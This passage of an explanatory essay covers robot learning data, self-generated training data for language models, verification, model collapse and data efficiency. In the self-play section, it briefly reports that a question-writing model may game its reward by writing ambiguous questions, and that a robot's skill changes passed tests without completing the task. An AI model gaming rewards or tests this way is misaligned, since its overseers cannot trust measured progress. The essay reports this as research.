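The a's are the commands in a recording, o is what the cameras and joint sensors showed, and c is the instruction. The model learns to give the recorded commands a high probability, much as a language model learns to give the next word a high probability.

The action expert produces commands by refining random ones, not by choosing from a list of tokens. It starts with 50 random commands and refines them over five steps, much as a video generator removes noise. This helps when people do a task in different ways. Suppose half the operators reached around the left side of a jug and half around the right. A network that predicted the average movement would knock the jug over, but one that refines random commands can reach around either side.

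In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, tells Patel that the main benefit of the earlier training on text and images is prior knowledge, such as what objects are and roughly where they are in a picture. Ai and colleagues tested this with instructions like "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", which π0.7 followed much better than Physical Intelligence's earlier models did. The link between soup and spoons comes from text and images, so nobody needs to have recorded a robot following that instruction. But the model still needs recordings of robots or people to learn how to close a gripper on a spoon.

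### How well the robots do

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them, it succeeds 60–80% of the time. When they tested it on sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never trained in, it clearly outperformed its two predecessors.

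The most surprising result was that π0.7 could fold a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had recorded people folding laundry only with smaller robots. It succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who were also folding a shirt with these arms for the first time. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, while operators of the smaller robots often tilted the gripper. So it had learned something more general than a sequence of joint positions. The operators would presumably have improved after a few more shirts, but the model would have needed more training.

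Language can also replace some of the movement data. The robot couldn't load a sweet potato into an air fryer when simply told to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps ("open the air fryer"). The company then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot did the task about as well as it had with the person's help, without anyone recording new arm movements. However, similar appliances had appeared in human video and outside datasets, and Ai and colleagues admit that with so much training data they can't always tell which tasks are new.

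Physical Intelligence also reports results from paying customers. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), the company says its earlier model π0.6 ran a robot at a laundry without help 92% of the time, so the robot needed help for nearly five minutes of every hour. On Physical Intelligence's website, a partner firm reports that its robots packed orders faster and more reliably with each new model, though the firm still has a team of people who step in remotely. All these figures, including those from the unfamiliar kitchens, come from the company or its partners, not from independent tests.

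### Practice on real robots

People's recordings teach a robot to do a task roughly as well as the people did it. To go further, the robot has to practise. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence does this. The robot attempts a task, and a person marks whether it succeeded. Each step costs one point, and failing costs many more. A separate network learns from these results to estimate V, which for an attempt that is going well is roughly minus the number of steps still to go. The benefit of a stretch of N steps is then

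$$A = -N + V_{after} - V_{before}$$

Suppose the robot needs 100 more steps to finish folding a shirt when it reaches for a sleeve, and ten steps later it needs 80 more. Then A is −10 − 80 + 100, or 10, so the movement saved ten steps. If the robot had fumbled the sleeve and then needed 110 more steps, A would be −20. A program labels each movement as good or bad according to A, and the model trains on both kinds with their labels. When the robot is in use, the developers ask the model for good movements. An operator can also take over partway through an attempt to correct a mistake, and the program always labels these corrections as good.

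Two rounds of 300 attempts each, without operator corrections, raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, this took at most about 33 hours of robot time. Assembling cardboard boxes took 600 unaided attempts and 360 corrected ones in each round. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, output more than doubled and failures fell by about half.

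These amounts of practice are small, but they came on top of tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. People also had to judge the attempts, step in and reset the scene. The robot explored mainly through small random variations in what it already did, so it was unlikely to discover a very different way to fold a shirt. This kind of self-improvement needs practice in the physical world, but perhaps only a few days for each task once the robot has a good starting point.

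### Twenty thousand hours of human hands

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human video can contribute to that starting point. The researchers, most of them at NVIDIA, used 20,854 hours of first-person video from homes, shops and workshops, covering 6,015 tasks. Software estimated how each person's wrists and fingers moved, then converted the finger movements into those of a robot hand with 22 joints. A vision-language-action model learned to predict the movements from the images.

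To test the effect of more data, the researchers trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of video. They then trained each model on a small number of robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, for five difficult tasks. One task was to separate a single card from a tightly stacked deck, and another was to draw liquid from one tube with a syringe and inject it into a second tube. The average score, which gives credit for partly completed tasks, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

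The models' error in predicting the movements in new human videos also fell steadily, following

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D$$

The paper gives D in hours, but that would make the error negative at 20,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. The error then falls from 0.024 to about 0.015, and each doubling of the data reduces it by about 0.002. This trend can't continue forever, because the error would reach zero at about 3 million hours.

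The robot's score rose by nearly 0.1 with each doubling of the data. If that continued, three more doublings, to about 165,000 hours, would make the score perfect. Zheng and colleagues don't make this forecast, and progress could easily slow as the remaining failures get harder to fix. They also tested each method only about 20 times per task, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

Human video worked best when combined with a little matching robot data. The researchers recorded about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar things in similar scenes, with the same camera positions. A model trained on both the large video collection and this matched set could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with a score of 0.88. It scored 0.55 for unscrewing water bottles. Models trained on only one of the two sets failed at this.

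The finger movements recorded in the video mattered too. When Zheng and colleagues removed them and kept only the wrist movements, the robot did poorly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. With finger movements included, it handled cards and bottle caps using only cameras and joint positions. This counts against the strongest form of Brooks's claim, that robots can't learn such skills without touch data. But a score of 0.71 is far below what a person would score, and the lack of touch data may be part of the reason.

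Another company, Generalist, claims similar progress with far more data. In November 2025 it said it had trained its model GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It also said that prediction error fell smoothly as the data grew, provided the model was large enough. These are the company's own figures, and lower prediction error is weaker evidence of skill than successfully completing tasks in an unfamiliar kitchen.

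### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, argued in a 2025 *Science Robotics* article that robots face a "100,000-year data gap". That is roughly how long one person would need to read the text that a large language model trains on. At 240 words a minute, day and night, someone would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time. The comparison assumes that an hour of robot experience is equivalent to an hour of reading, and that robots will need as many hours of data as language models do.

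On those assumptions, Generalist's 270,000 hours are only about 31 years. At 10,000 hours a week, it would take nearly 1,700 years to close the gap. A large fleet would be much faster. If 10,000 robots each worked 16 hours a day, then in a year they would record

$$10{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 = 58.4 \text{ million hours} \approx 6{,}700 \text{ years}$$

They would close the gap in about 15 years, and 150,000 robots would close it in one. Closing it is therefore more feasible than it sounds, provided the robots are useful enough for somebody to pay for them. Goldberg suggests using conventional engineering to make robots reliable now, so that they can collect data while they earn money. Levine told Patel that he doesn't know how much data robots will need in total, and thinks it's more useful to ask how much they need before they can do paid work and keep collecting more.

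But this calculation counts only hours, which can be very repetitive. A robot that packs one box a minute on this schedule will pack about 350,000 boxes a year. It might learn a lot about boxes from the first few thousand, but it would learn almost nothing from the last 300,000 unless something unusual happened. A fleet of 150,000 such robots would close Goldberg's gap without recording any other task, such as peeling an apple. Even within one task, as Levine says, each moment is so similar to the one before that a huge recording may contain little information.

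Several experiments suggest that a robot's skill depends on the variety of its training data, not only the amount. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research which found that robots handle new situations better after training with more kinds of objects and places, while extra demonstrations in the same setting soon stop helping. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the 20% of its data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the first was much worse at new tasks. Existing datasets also differ in variety. EgoVerse has less than twice as many hours as Apple's collection but about ten times as many tasks.

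Data quality matters too, though a good method can make use of poor recordings. Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them. With ordinary training, adding the slower, clumsier recordings could make the model worse. Adding them improved the model when each recording had labels for its speed, quality and mistakes. The model could learn from a clumsy fold without copying it, because the developers later asked it for top quality and no mistakes.

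Robots might also need far less than 100,000 years of experience, since they learn so much from text and images, or they might need more, because text is already a condensed summary of what people found worth writing down. Goldberg's number illustrates well how little robot data there is, but it is a poor basis for predicting when robots will become skilled.

### Practice in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and no one has to reset them after a fall. Sim-to-real transfer is difficult because no simulator matches the world exactly. A robot trained with one value for friction may slip on a real floor where the friction is different.

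A common remedy, called domain randomisation, is to vary the simulator. For each attempt, it picks new values for things like friction, weight, motor strength, lighting and the delay before a command takes effect. Training then looks for the parameters θ that do best on average:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[R(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

Here ξ is one setting of the simulator, p(ξ) is the range of settings the engineers chose, and R is the robot's score. If the robot can walk on everything from ice to rubber, it should be able to walk on a real floor, where the friction is probably somewhere in between.

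This has worked much better for walking than for handling objects. Engineers know the robot's weight and dimensions, and most floors are firm. A robot can also keep its balance mainly by sensing its joints and tilt, without interpreting pictures. The objects it handles vary widely in shape and material, and many bend, spill or break.

A cautious gait may also work on nearly every floor, while no single grip suits every object. Suppose a gripper holds a 200-gram peach, which weighs about 2 newtons, between two fingers. If μ is the coefficient of friction, each finger must press with a force F of at least

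$$F = \frac{2}{2\mu} = \frac{1}{\mu}$$

That is 2 newtons with a μ of 0.5, and 4 newtons with a μ of 0.25. If the peach bruises at 3 newtons, a robot that learned to grip hard enough for the slipperiest peach in the simulator will bruise an ordinary one. The robot could do better by feeling when the peach starts to slip, but the simulator would then have to model both the slipping and the sensor accurately.

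Martial Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, draws a similar contrast in ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026). He says that people have a general model of walking in their nervous system, so someone with a sore knee adjusts without thinking. Picking up a mug, by contrast, involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and the contact with the cup. Zheng and colleagues divided the work this way when they tested their method on a legged robot. Their model controlled the upper body, and a separate controller kept the robot balanced.

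A simulator, like a learned world model, can also mislead developers about how well training is going. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, accepts that a robot has improved on human demonstrations only if the improvement holds up on independent test tasks and when something physically disturbs the robot.

### Better control software without retraining

Robots can also improve without more data. In *RoboArchitect* (October 2026), Wu, Huang and colleagues left the robot models unchanged and had an AI system rewrite the software around them. This software controls when to follow the model's commands, when to use other tools and when to move the arm directly. The first version only passes the model's commands to the simulated robot. A coding model, Claude Opus 5, then analyzes recordings of the attempts, identifies what went wrong and writes a new version. The system keeps the new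 version only if it succeeds more often on the practice attempts, and stops after at most five rounds.

Across ten combinations of robot models and benchmarks, average success rose from 9.7% to 43.3% in scenes outside the practice set, and from 12.7% to 40.2% on new tasks. Many of the changes were simple. When one model kept pushing the arm into a juice carton, the new software detected the jam and lifted the arm clear. The software could also store experience from one attempt for later ones. For example, it recorded that closing the gripper at 18% of a carrot's height lifted nothing, while closing it at 45% worked.

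The gains were largest for X-VLA, a general robot model that hadn't trained on the benchmarks. Wu and colleagues compared the new software with a version of X-VLA retrained for each benchmark:

| Benchmark and test | Original X-VLA | With new software | Retrained X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLABench, new scenes | 7.3% | 52.6% | 35.2% |
| VLABench, new tasks | 1.2% | 72.5% | 32.1% |
| WidowX, new scenes | 0% | 87.5% | 70.8% |
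| WidowX, new tasks | 0% | 66.7% | 87.5% |

The VLABench figures include credit for partly completed tasks. On WidowX, the original X-VLA commanded the gripper to stay open at every step, so the new software learned to ignore X-VLA and control the arm itself. The software did much the same on VLABench. These results therefore show that a program with good tools can outperform a robot model in an unfamiliar setting, not that X-VLA had hidden skills. Without the two X-VLA combinations, the average still rises from about 11% to 37% in new scenes and from 16% to 33% on new tasks.

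Results varied for models that had already trained on the benchmark. In new scenes, SmolVLA rose from 20% to 49.3% on RoboCerebra, while RLDX-1 barely changed on RoboCasa-365, going from 27.9% to 27.8%. Wu and colleagues also had the coding model write a single program for four benchmarks. When they combined this program with versions of X-VLA retrained for each benchmark, the average score rose only from 45.9% to 47.0%. So new software can sometimes replace training that a model lacks, but it doesn't reliably improve a model that already has that training. The software also relied on networks that find objects and suggest grips, and those networks needed their own training data.

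This is evidence that an AI system can make robots more capable using only computing power and a simulator, so some of robotics might improve inside a data centre. But most of the tasks involved picking things up and putting them down, and every test took place in simulation. Wu and colleagues leave tests on real robots, and on tasks that need finer finger control, to later research.

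## Whether AI systems can make their own training data

RoboArchitect's practice attempts required only computing time, because a simulator ran and scored them. AI companies have good reason to want more data like this, since the supply of human-written text is limited.

### How much human text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study for Epoch AI, estimates the supply of text on the indexed web. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which multiply to about 440 trillion tokens. The study's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

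Much of this text is too poor to use, but models can train on the good part more than once. Villalobos and colleagues think 10–40% of it is worth training on, and that training on that part repeatedly could be as useful as having up to five times as much text. If 20% is usable and repetition triples its value, for example, the effective stock is about 306 trillion tokens, close to their estimate of 300 trillion. The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach about 330 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues expect models to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year.

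The allowance for repetition comes from experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that repeating data could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. So a company with 25 trillion tokens could do about as well as one with 100 trillion by training on its text four times. Each further pass adds less, and even endless repetition would be worth no more than 3 to 15 times the original text. Repetition also doesn't add skills that are missing from the text.

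It's hard to tell how much of the stock AI companies have used since then. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives only "more than 10 trillion" tokens, which could mean 11 trillion or 200 trillion. Forethought thinks the shortage of good internet text held back progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. Reinforcement learning produces its own data, so the supply of text matters less if the method keeps working.

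### Learning chess from the rules

DeepMind's AlphaZero is the clearest example of a system that made all its own data. Its network looks at a chess position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate v of who will win. A search program then looks ahead from the promising moves, using the network to judge the positions it reaches, and usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends. Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, training minimises

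$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

Here z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), p<sub>a</sub> is the network's probability for move a, and π<sub>a</sub> is the share of the search devoted to that move. Suppose the network gives a bishop move a probability of 10%, but the search shows that the move wins a piece, and 70% of the search goes to it. Training moves the network's probability from 10% towards 70%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

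The rules of chess gave AlphaZero a perfect verifier, so it needed no human games and wasn't limited by their quality. Because it played against itself, its opponent also improved exactly as fast as it did. A model learning to write programs has no such opponent, so something else has to supply problems of the right difficulty.

### A model that sets its own exercises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a language model write the problems itself. The same model proposed short Python exercises and solved them, and Python checked the answers. Take a program that squares a number and adds 1, so that an input of 3 gives 10. It can be the basis for three kinds of exercise:

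- Given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
- Given the program and the output 10, find an input that produces it. Python runs the program on the answer, so −3 is also correct.
- Given a short description and some inputs with their outputs, write a program that also gets the hidden examples right.

Python rejected exercises that crashed, used certain risky packages or gave different outputs when run twice. The model also earned a reward for the exercises it proposed. If s is the share of attempts that solved an exercise, the reward was

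$$r_{propose} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An exercise that the model solved in two of eight attempts scored 0.75, while one that it always or never solved scored zero. This scoring encouraged difficult but solvable exercises. The only example the researchers supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged.

The table shows average scores on standard tests of mathematics and programming, none of which the model practised on.

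| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 points. Most of its gain came in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although it had practised only on programs. But several models trained on human mathematics problems did better at mathematics, with the best scoring 45.8. Llama also gained more from human problems (4.5 points) than from its own (3.2). The "zero" in the name refers only to the number of human-written exercises, since all these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code.

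Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used two copies of one model in *R-Zero*, a Challenger and a Solver. The Challenger earns rewards for writing questions at the edge of what the Solver can do, and the Solver earns rewards for answering them. Huang and colleagues report that this raised the scores of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. A larger Qwen model gained 3.81 points in general reasoning after three rounds.

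### Why self-play stalls

AlphaZero improved until it was far beyond any human player, but the language-model versions tend to level off much sooner. In *Absolute Zero*, the smallest Qwen model seemed to stop improving at the kinds of exercise it made for itself after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trained models to search for information with a similar method and found little or no improvement after the second round.

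One possible reason is that the exercises become repetitive. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that questions can look different but need the same skill. A question about a tap filling a bath and one about a train crossing a bridge might both require dividing a quantity by a rate. The question writer can also repeat old types of question in later rounds if it only has to avoid repetition within each batch.

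The question writer may also learn to game its reward, which is how a study cited in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) explains the plateau. For example, a Challenger rewarded when the Solver sometimes fails could write ambiguous questions instead of difficult ones. Changing the target difficulty may not be enough to fix this. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) rewarded Absolute Zero most for exercises it solved half the time, and the model's final accuracy fell by 2%.

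The solver's score doesn't reliably show whether self-training is working, because the difficulty of the questions changes. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the score dropped sharply each time the Challenger produced a new set of harder questions. Such a drop could happen even while the model was improving, and the score could rise without any improvement if the questions got easier. Researchers therefore need separate tests to measure progress.

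### When checking adds information

Python knows the answer to every exercise in *Absolute Zero*, but most checkers make mistakes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. A checker accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The kept answers are 75% right, and training on them should improve the model. If p is the model's accuracy, a is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and b is the share of wrong answers it accepts, the accuracy of the kept data is

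$$q = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

A checker no better than chance accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. If a model produces 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones and the checker keeps half of each, the model trains on 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so its training data is still 40% right.

Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the advantage that a checker provides. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap as positive when the answers a checker selects are right more often than the model's answers overall. *Mind the Gap* (2024) predicts a gap wherever checking an answer is easier than producing one. For instance, solving a sudoku takes much longer than checking a finished one.

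The formula only requires a to be larger than b, which is a weaker condition than the one people often give, that checking must be more reliable than producing. If the model is right 95% of the time, the checker in the example misjudges 10.5% of the answers, so it makes more mistakes than the model, but 98.8% of the answers it keeps are right.

Repeated rounds help only if the checker's mistakes vary. Suppose the model is right 75% of the time after the first round. If the checker again accepts 90% of right answers and a random 20% of wrong ones, the next set of kept answers is 93% right. But the checker may have accepted the 12 wrong answers because they all contain an error it can't detect, such as a confusion between miles and kilometres. The model would then have learned to make that error in a quarter of its answers, and the checker would accept it every time. The data would stay at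 75% right, or get slightly better or worse by chance, however many rounds the company runs.

A model that checks itself is especially prone to this problem. One common method is to ask the same question many times and treat the most frequent answer as correct. This works well if the model is right 40% of the time and its mistakes all differ, but if it makes the same mistake 45% of the time, the vote selects that mistake. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that majority voting was more accurate than single answers on three of its test sets, so the method can help, but training on the winning answers may also make a model more likely to repeat its mistakes.

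Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and ranked ways of checking a model's work by reliability. Proof checkers rank highest, followed by running a program, asking another trained model to judge, and relying on the model's own confidence. Systems with more reliable checks have generally shown stronger self-improvement, though Chen and colleagues describe this as a qualitative pattern and haven't measured it. In one study they cite, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%. A single outside check in the third round restarted their progress.

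### Model collapse

Self-training can also fail because the data loses variety. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually degenerate. Researchers call this model collapse.

Part of this happens through chance alone. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human text, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 words. The probability that the word never appears is

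$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the next model learns only from that sample, there is a 37% chance that the word will be missing from its training data, and then no later model can recover it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain much rarer things, such as the name of an apple variety grown in only one village.

Keeping the original text in every training set prevents this kind of loss. If half of each set is human text, the word still makes up at least one in every 2,000 words, however many generations pass. Chen and colleagues list mixing in real data as one of several ways to prevent collapse, and Forethought notes that with current methods, purely synthetic data often works less well than a mix of synthetic and human data. Model collapse is therefore a strong reason to keep human data but only a weak reason to avoid adding synthetic data to it.

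A reliable checker doesn't completely remove the danger, because it can reject every wrong answer and still leave the model with many versions of the same right one. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's success at programming rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though the reward came from actually checking each program. They conclude that some outside signal is necessary, but that nobody knows how much is enough.

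### New abilities or better odds

Even when self-training works, it may only make a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. In 2025, Yue and colleagues tested this by letting models attempt each problem many times and counting it as solved if any attempt was right.

An invented example shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose an untrained model has a 5% chance on each of 90 problems and no realistic chance on another 10. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 70 of the problems and no realistic chance on the other 30:

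| Attempts per problem | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 63 |
| 256 | 90 | 70 |

Users would notice a large improvement, but the model can no longer solve 20 problems that it could solve before. Several studies that year found a milder version of this pattern and concluded that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on two Absolute Zero models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Self-play helped when the models had only a few attempts, but the original models did better with many. This disadvantage was smaller than usual for reinforcement learning and wasn't statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that the changing supply of exercises kept the models' answers more varied, and cite later work in which more varied practice problems sustained the gains even with many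 attempts.

They also argue that self-play can never reach a solution to which the original model gave no probability, because training can reinforce only what the model produces. This is true, but a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so the practical limit is which solutions turn up in a feasible number of attempts. That limit moves as the model improves. Similarly, someone who practises each half of a proof until it is routine is much more likely to find the whole proof than someone who is unsure of both halves.

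A discovery can also be "already in the model" without anyone knowing it. FunSearch, a DeepMind system, used a language model to generate many programs and kept the ones that scored best. Chen and colleagues describe how it found new constructions for a problem about sets of points, improving on mathematicians' best results. If a model produces a discovery once in a million attempts and a checker identifies it, training on it gives the next model a better starting point. The experiments on small models suggest that this process often stalls after a few rounds, but they don't show that there is a fixed limit.

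### How far the loops have closed

In nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, the feedback is automatic but people still choose the objective and review the results. Very few systems generate, check and apply their own improvements without human review, and fewer still can also change the standard they use to judge improvements. The most complete example in the survey is a system that spent several weeks improving the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model. Partway through, its practice score was rising but its score on an outside test was not, so it changed how it chose between candidates. People had set its goal and supplied the outside test.

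Most studies also don't test whether a system has become better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies whose researchers call their systems recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the result on tasks that hadn't been used to select it, and 22% ran the whole process at least twice and tested each result. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, four compared the old and new methods from the same starting point with the same budget. A separate survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found some evidence of better improvement methods in limited settings but none of reliably accelerating progress. Neither survey can rule out stronger results that AI companies haven't published.

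### When the check happens in the world

Robots can also learn by attempting a task, checking the result and training on what worked, as Physical Intelligence's laundry robots already do. Running many arms at once makes the speed of each one less of an obstacle. In each step of *Absolute Zero*, the model solved 192 exercises, or 38,400 over 200 steps. At one minute per attempt, one robot arm would need 640 hours to do the same number, so 27 arms could finish in a day if something reset the objects for them. This estimate excludes the extra attempts used to measure how difficult each exercise is.

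A more serious problem is that robotics has nothing like Python, which can work out the answer to almost any exercise a model invents, including new ones. To find out how hard it can squeeze a certain peach, a robot model has to squeeze peaches or rely on a simulator. Its exercises are therefore limited to the objects it has or what somebody has programmed into the simulator.

The checks are also less reliable. Suppose a camera accepts 90% of the apples that an orchard robot picks cleanly and 20% of those it bruises, because it can't see bruises on the underside. As before, if 40% of the robot's picks are clean at the start, 75% of the picks it keeps will be clean. But training on those picks will teach it to bruise apples on the underside, and further practice with the same camera won't correct this. A simulator that models bruising badly causes the same problem on a much larger scale, because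 it can accept millions of bad picks in a night. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite a robotics study in which changes to a robot's skills kept passing their tests, yet the robot never completed the task.

Measuring such an error takes far less real data than learning the whole skill. If a person cuts open 100 apples the camera or simulator approved and finds 75 clean, the true share of clean apples among those approved is probably between about 66% and 84%. That is enough to show that the check is misleading, but the developers would still need to find out which grips cause the bruises and build a sensor or simulator that can detect them.

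## How much data a learner needs, and whether a better method would carry over to physical tasks

A robot that needs a million attempts to learn to grip an apple has to do most of its practice in a simulator, despite the simulator's faults, while one that needs a hundred can practise on real apples. Davidson expects AI systems inside a data centre to invent a learning method that needs as little practice as a person does. Reed doubts that they could develop or test one there.

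### Two hundred million words

In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that makes

$$2{,}000 \times 16 \times 365 \times 18 \approx 210 \text{ million words by the age of 18}$$

Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion is 100,000 times 200 million, so it hardly matters that a token is often shorter than a word.

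Like LeCun, Patel points to teenagers, who he says can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training data, he thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. That seems about right for Tesla, whose customers have driven roughly 10 billion miles with its driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 333 million hours, or about 3,600 times a 16-year-old's waking life. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, which at the same speed is only about 70 times a 16-year-old's waking life. Neither figure equals the amount of training data, though, since Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles and much of Tesla's driving is probably repetitive.

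### What people bring to a new task

Critics say these comparisons match an experienced person against a network that starts with no knowledge. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the graphics of a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and monsters. The average time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of the players' usual speed therefore came from what they already knew.

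Some of that knowledge might come from evolution, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold much of it. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, though its 3 billion letters take up only about 0.75 gigabytes at two bits each. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings and goals for learning, and that people acquire the equivalent of a model's parameters during their lives.

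Patel estimates that sensory experience brings a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. With 50 billion for the person and 50 trillion for the model, the gap would shrink to 1,000-fold. Some critics, like LeCun, count more of what the eyes send to the brain and conclude that a child receives at least as much data as a leading model. Patel responds by pointing to blind and deaf people, who receive less sensory data, and adds that deaf people who sign and read may take in far fewer than 200 million words.

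It may be fairer to compare an experienced person with a trained model that meets something new in its prompt. A language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use a new programming library after reading the manual once. A commenter on Patel's website, Dwarkesh, suggests that models may even learn a new language this way from less data than a person needs. Forethought also considers learning within a prompt far more efficient than training, but says it still has big weaknesses. Davidson expects it to work much better once a model can store its internal "thoughts" in the context as well as words.

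Byrnes makes a stronger version of the driving comparison, saying that no known general-purpose algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. One critic blames this partly on hardware. A Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, while a brain has over 100 trillion synapses. The critic gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but nobody has tried this.

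### How much a bigger model would help

Larger models do learn more from each token. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper, measured this by fitting a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^a} + \frac{B}{D^b}$$

L is the average prediction penalty, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the penalty that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty from having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty from having too little data.

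Patel uses the formula to ask how much data a company could save with an infinitely large model. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. If a company has split its budget in the best way, making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller won't change the penalty. This means that

$$a\,\frac{A}{N^a} = b\,\frac{B}{D^b}$$

so the parameter term is b/a times the data term. In an infinitely large model, the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a without making predictions worse overall, which lets the company reduce its data by a factor of

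$$\left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

With the published values, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this is 1.82<sup>3.57</sup>, or about 8.5. The other constants cancel, so the saving is the same for any budget.

The published values contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) made another fit, with a and b set equal. Neither correction changes the saving much:

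| Fit | a | b | Reduction in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |

A different formula doesn't help Patel's opponents either. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) argue that parameters and data don't affect the penalty independently, so their formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power. The same calculation with the exponents from their four main fits gives savings of 2.6 to 8.6 times. All of these figures extrapolate to a model that nobody could build, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula becomes less accurate the further researchers extrapolate.

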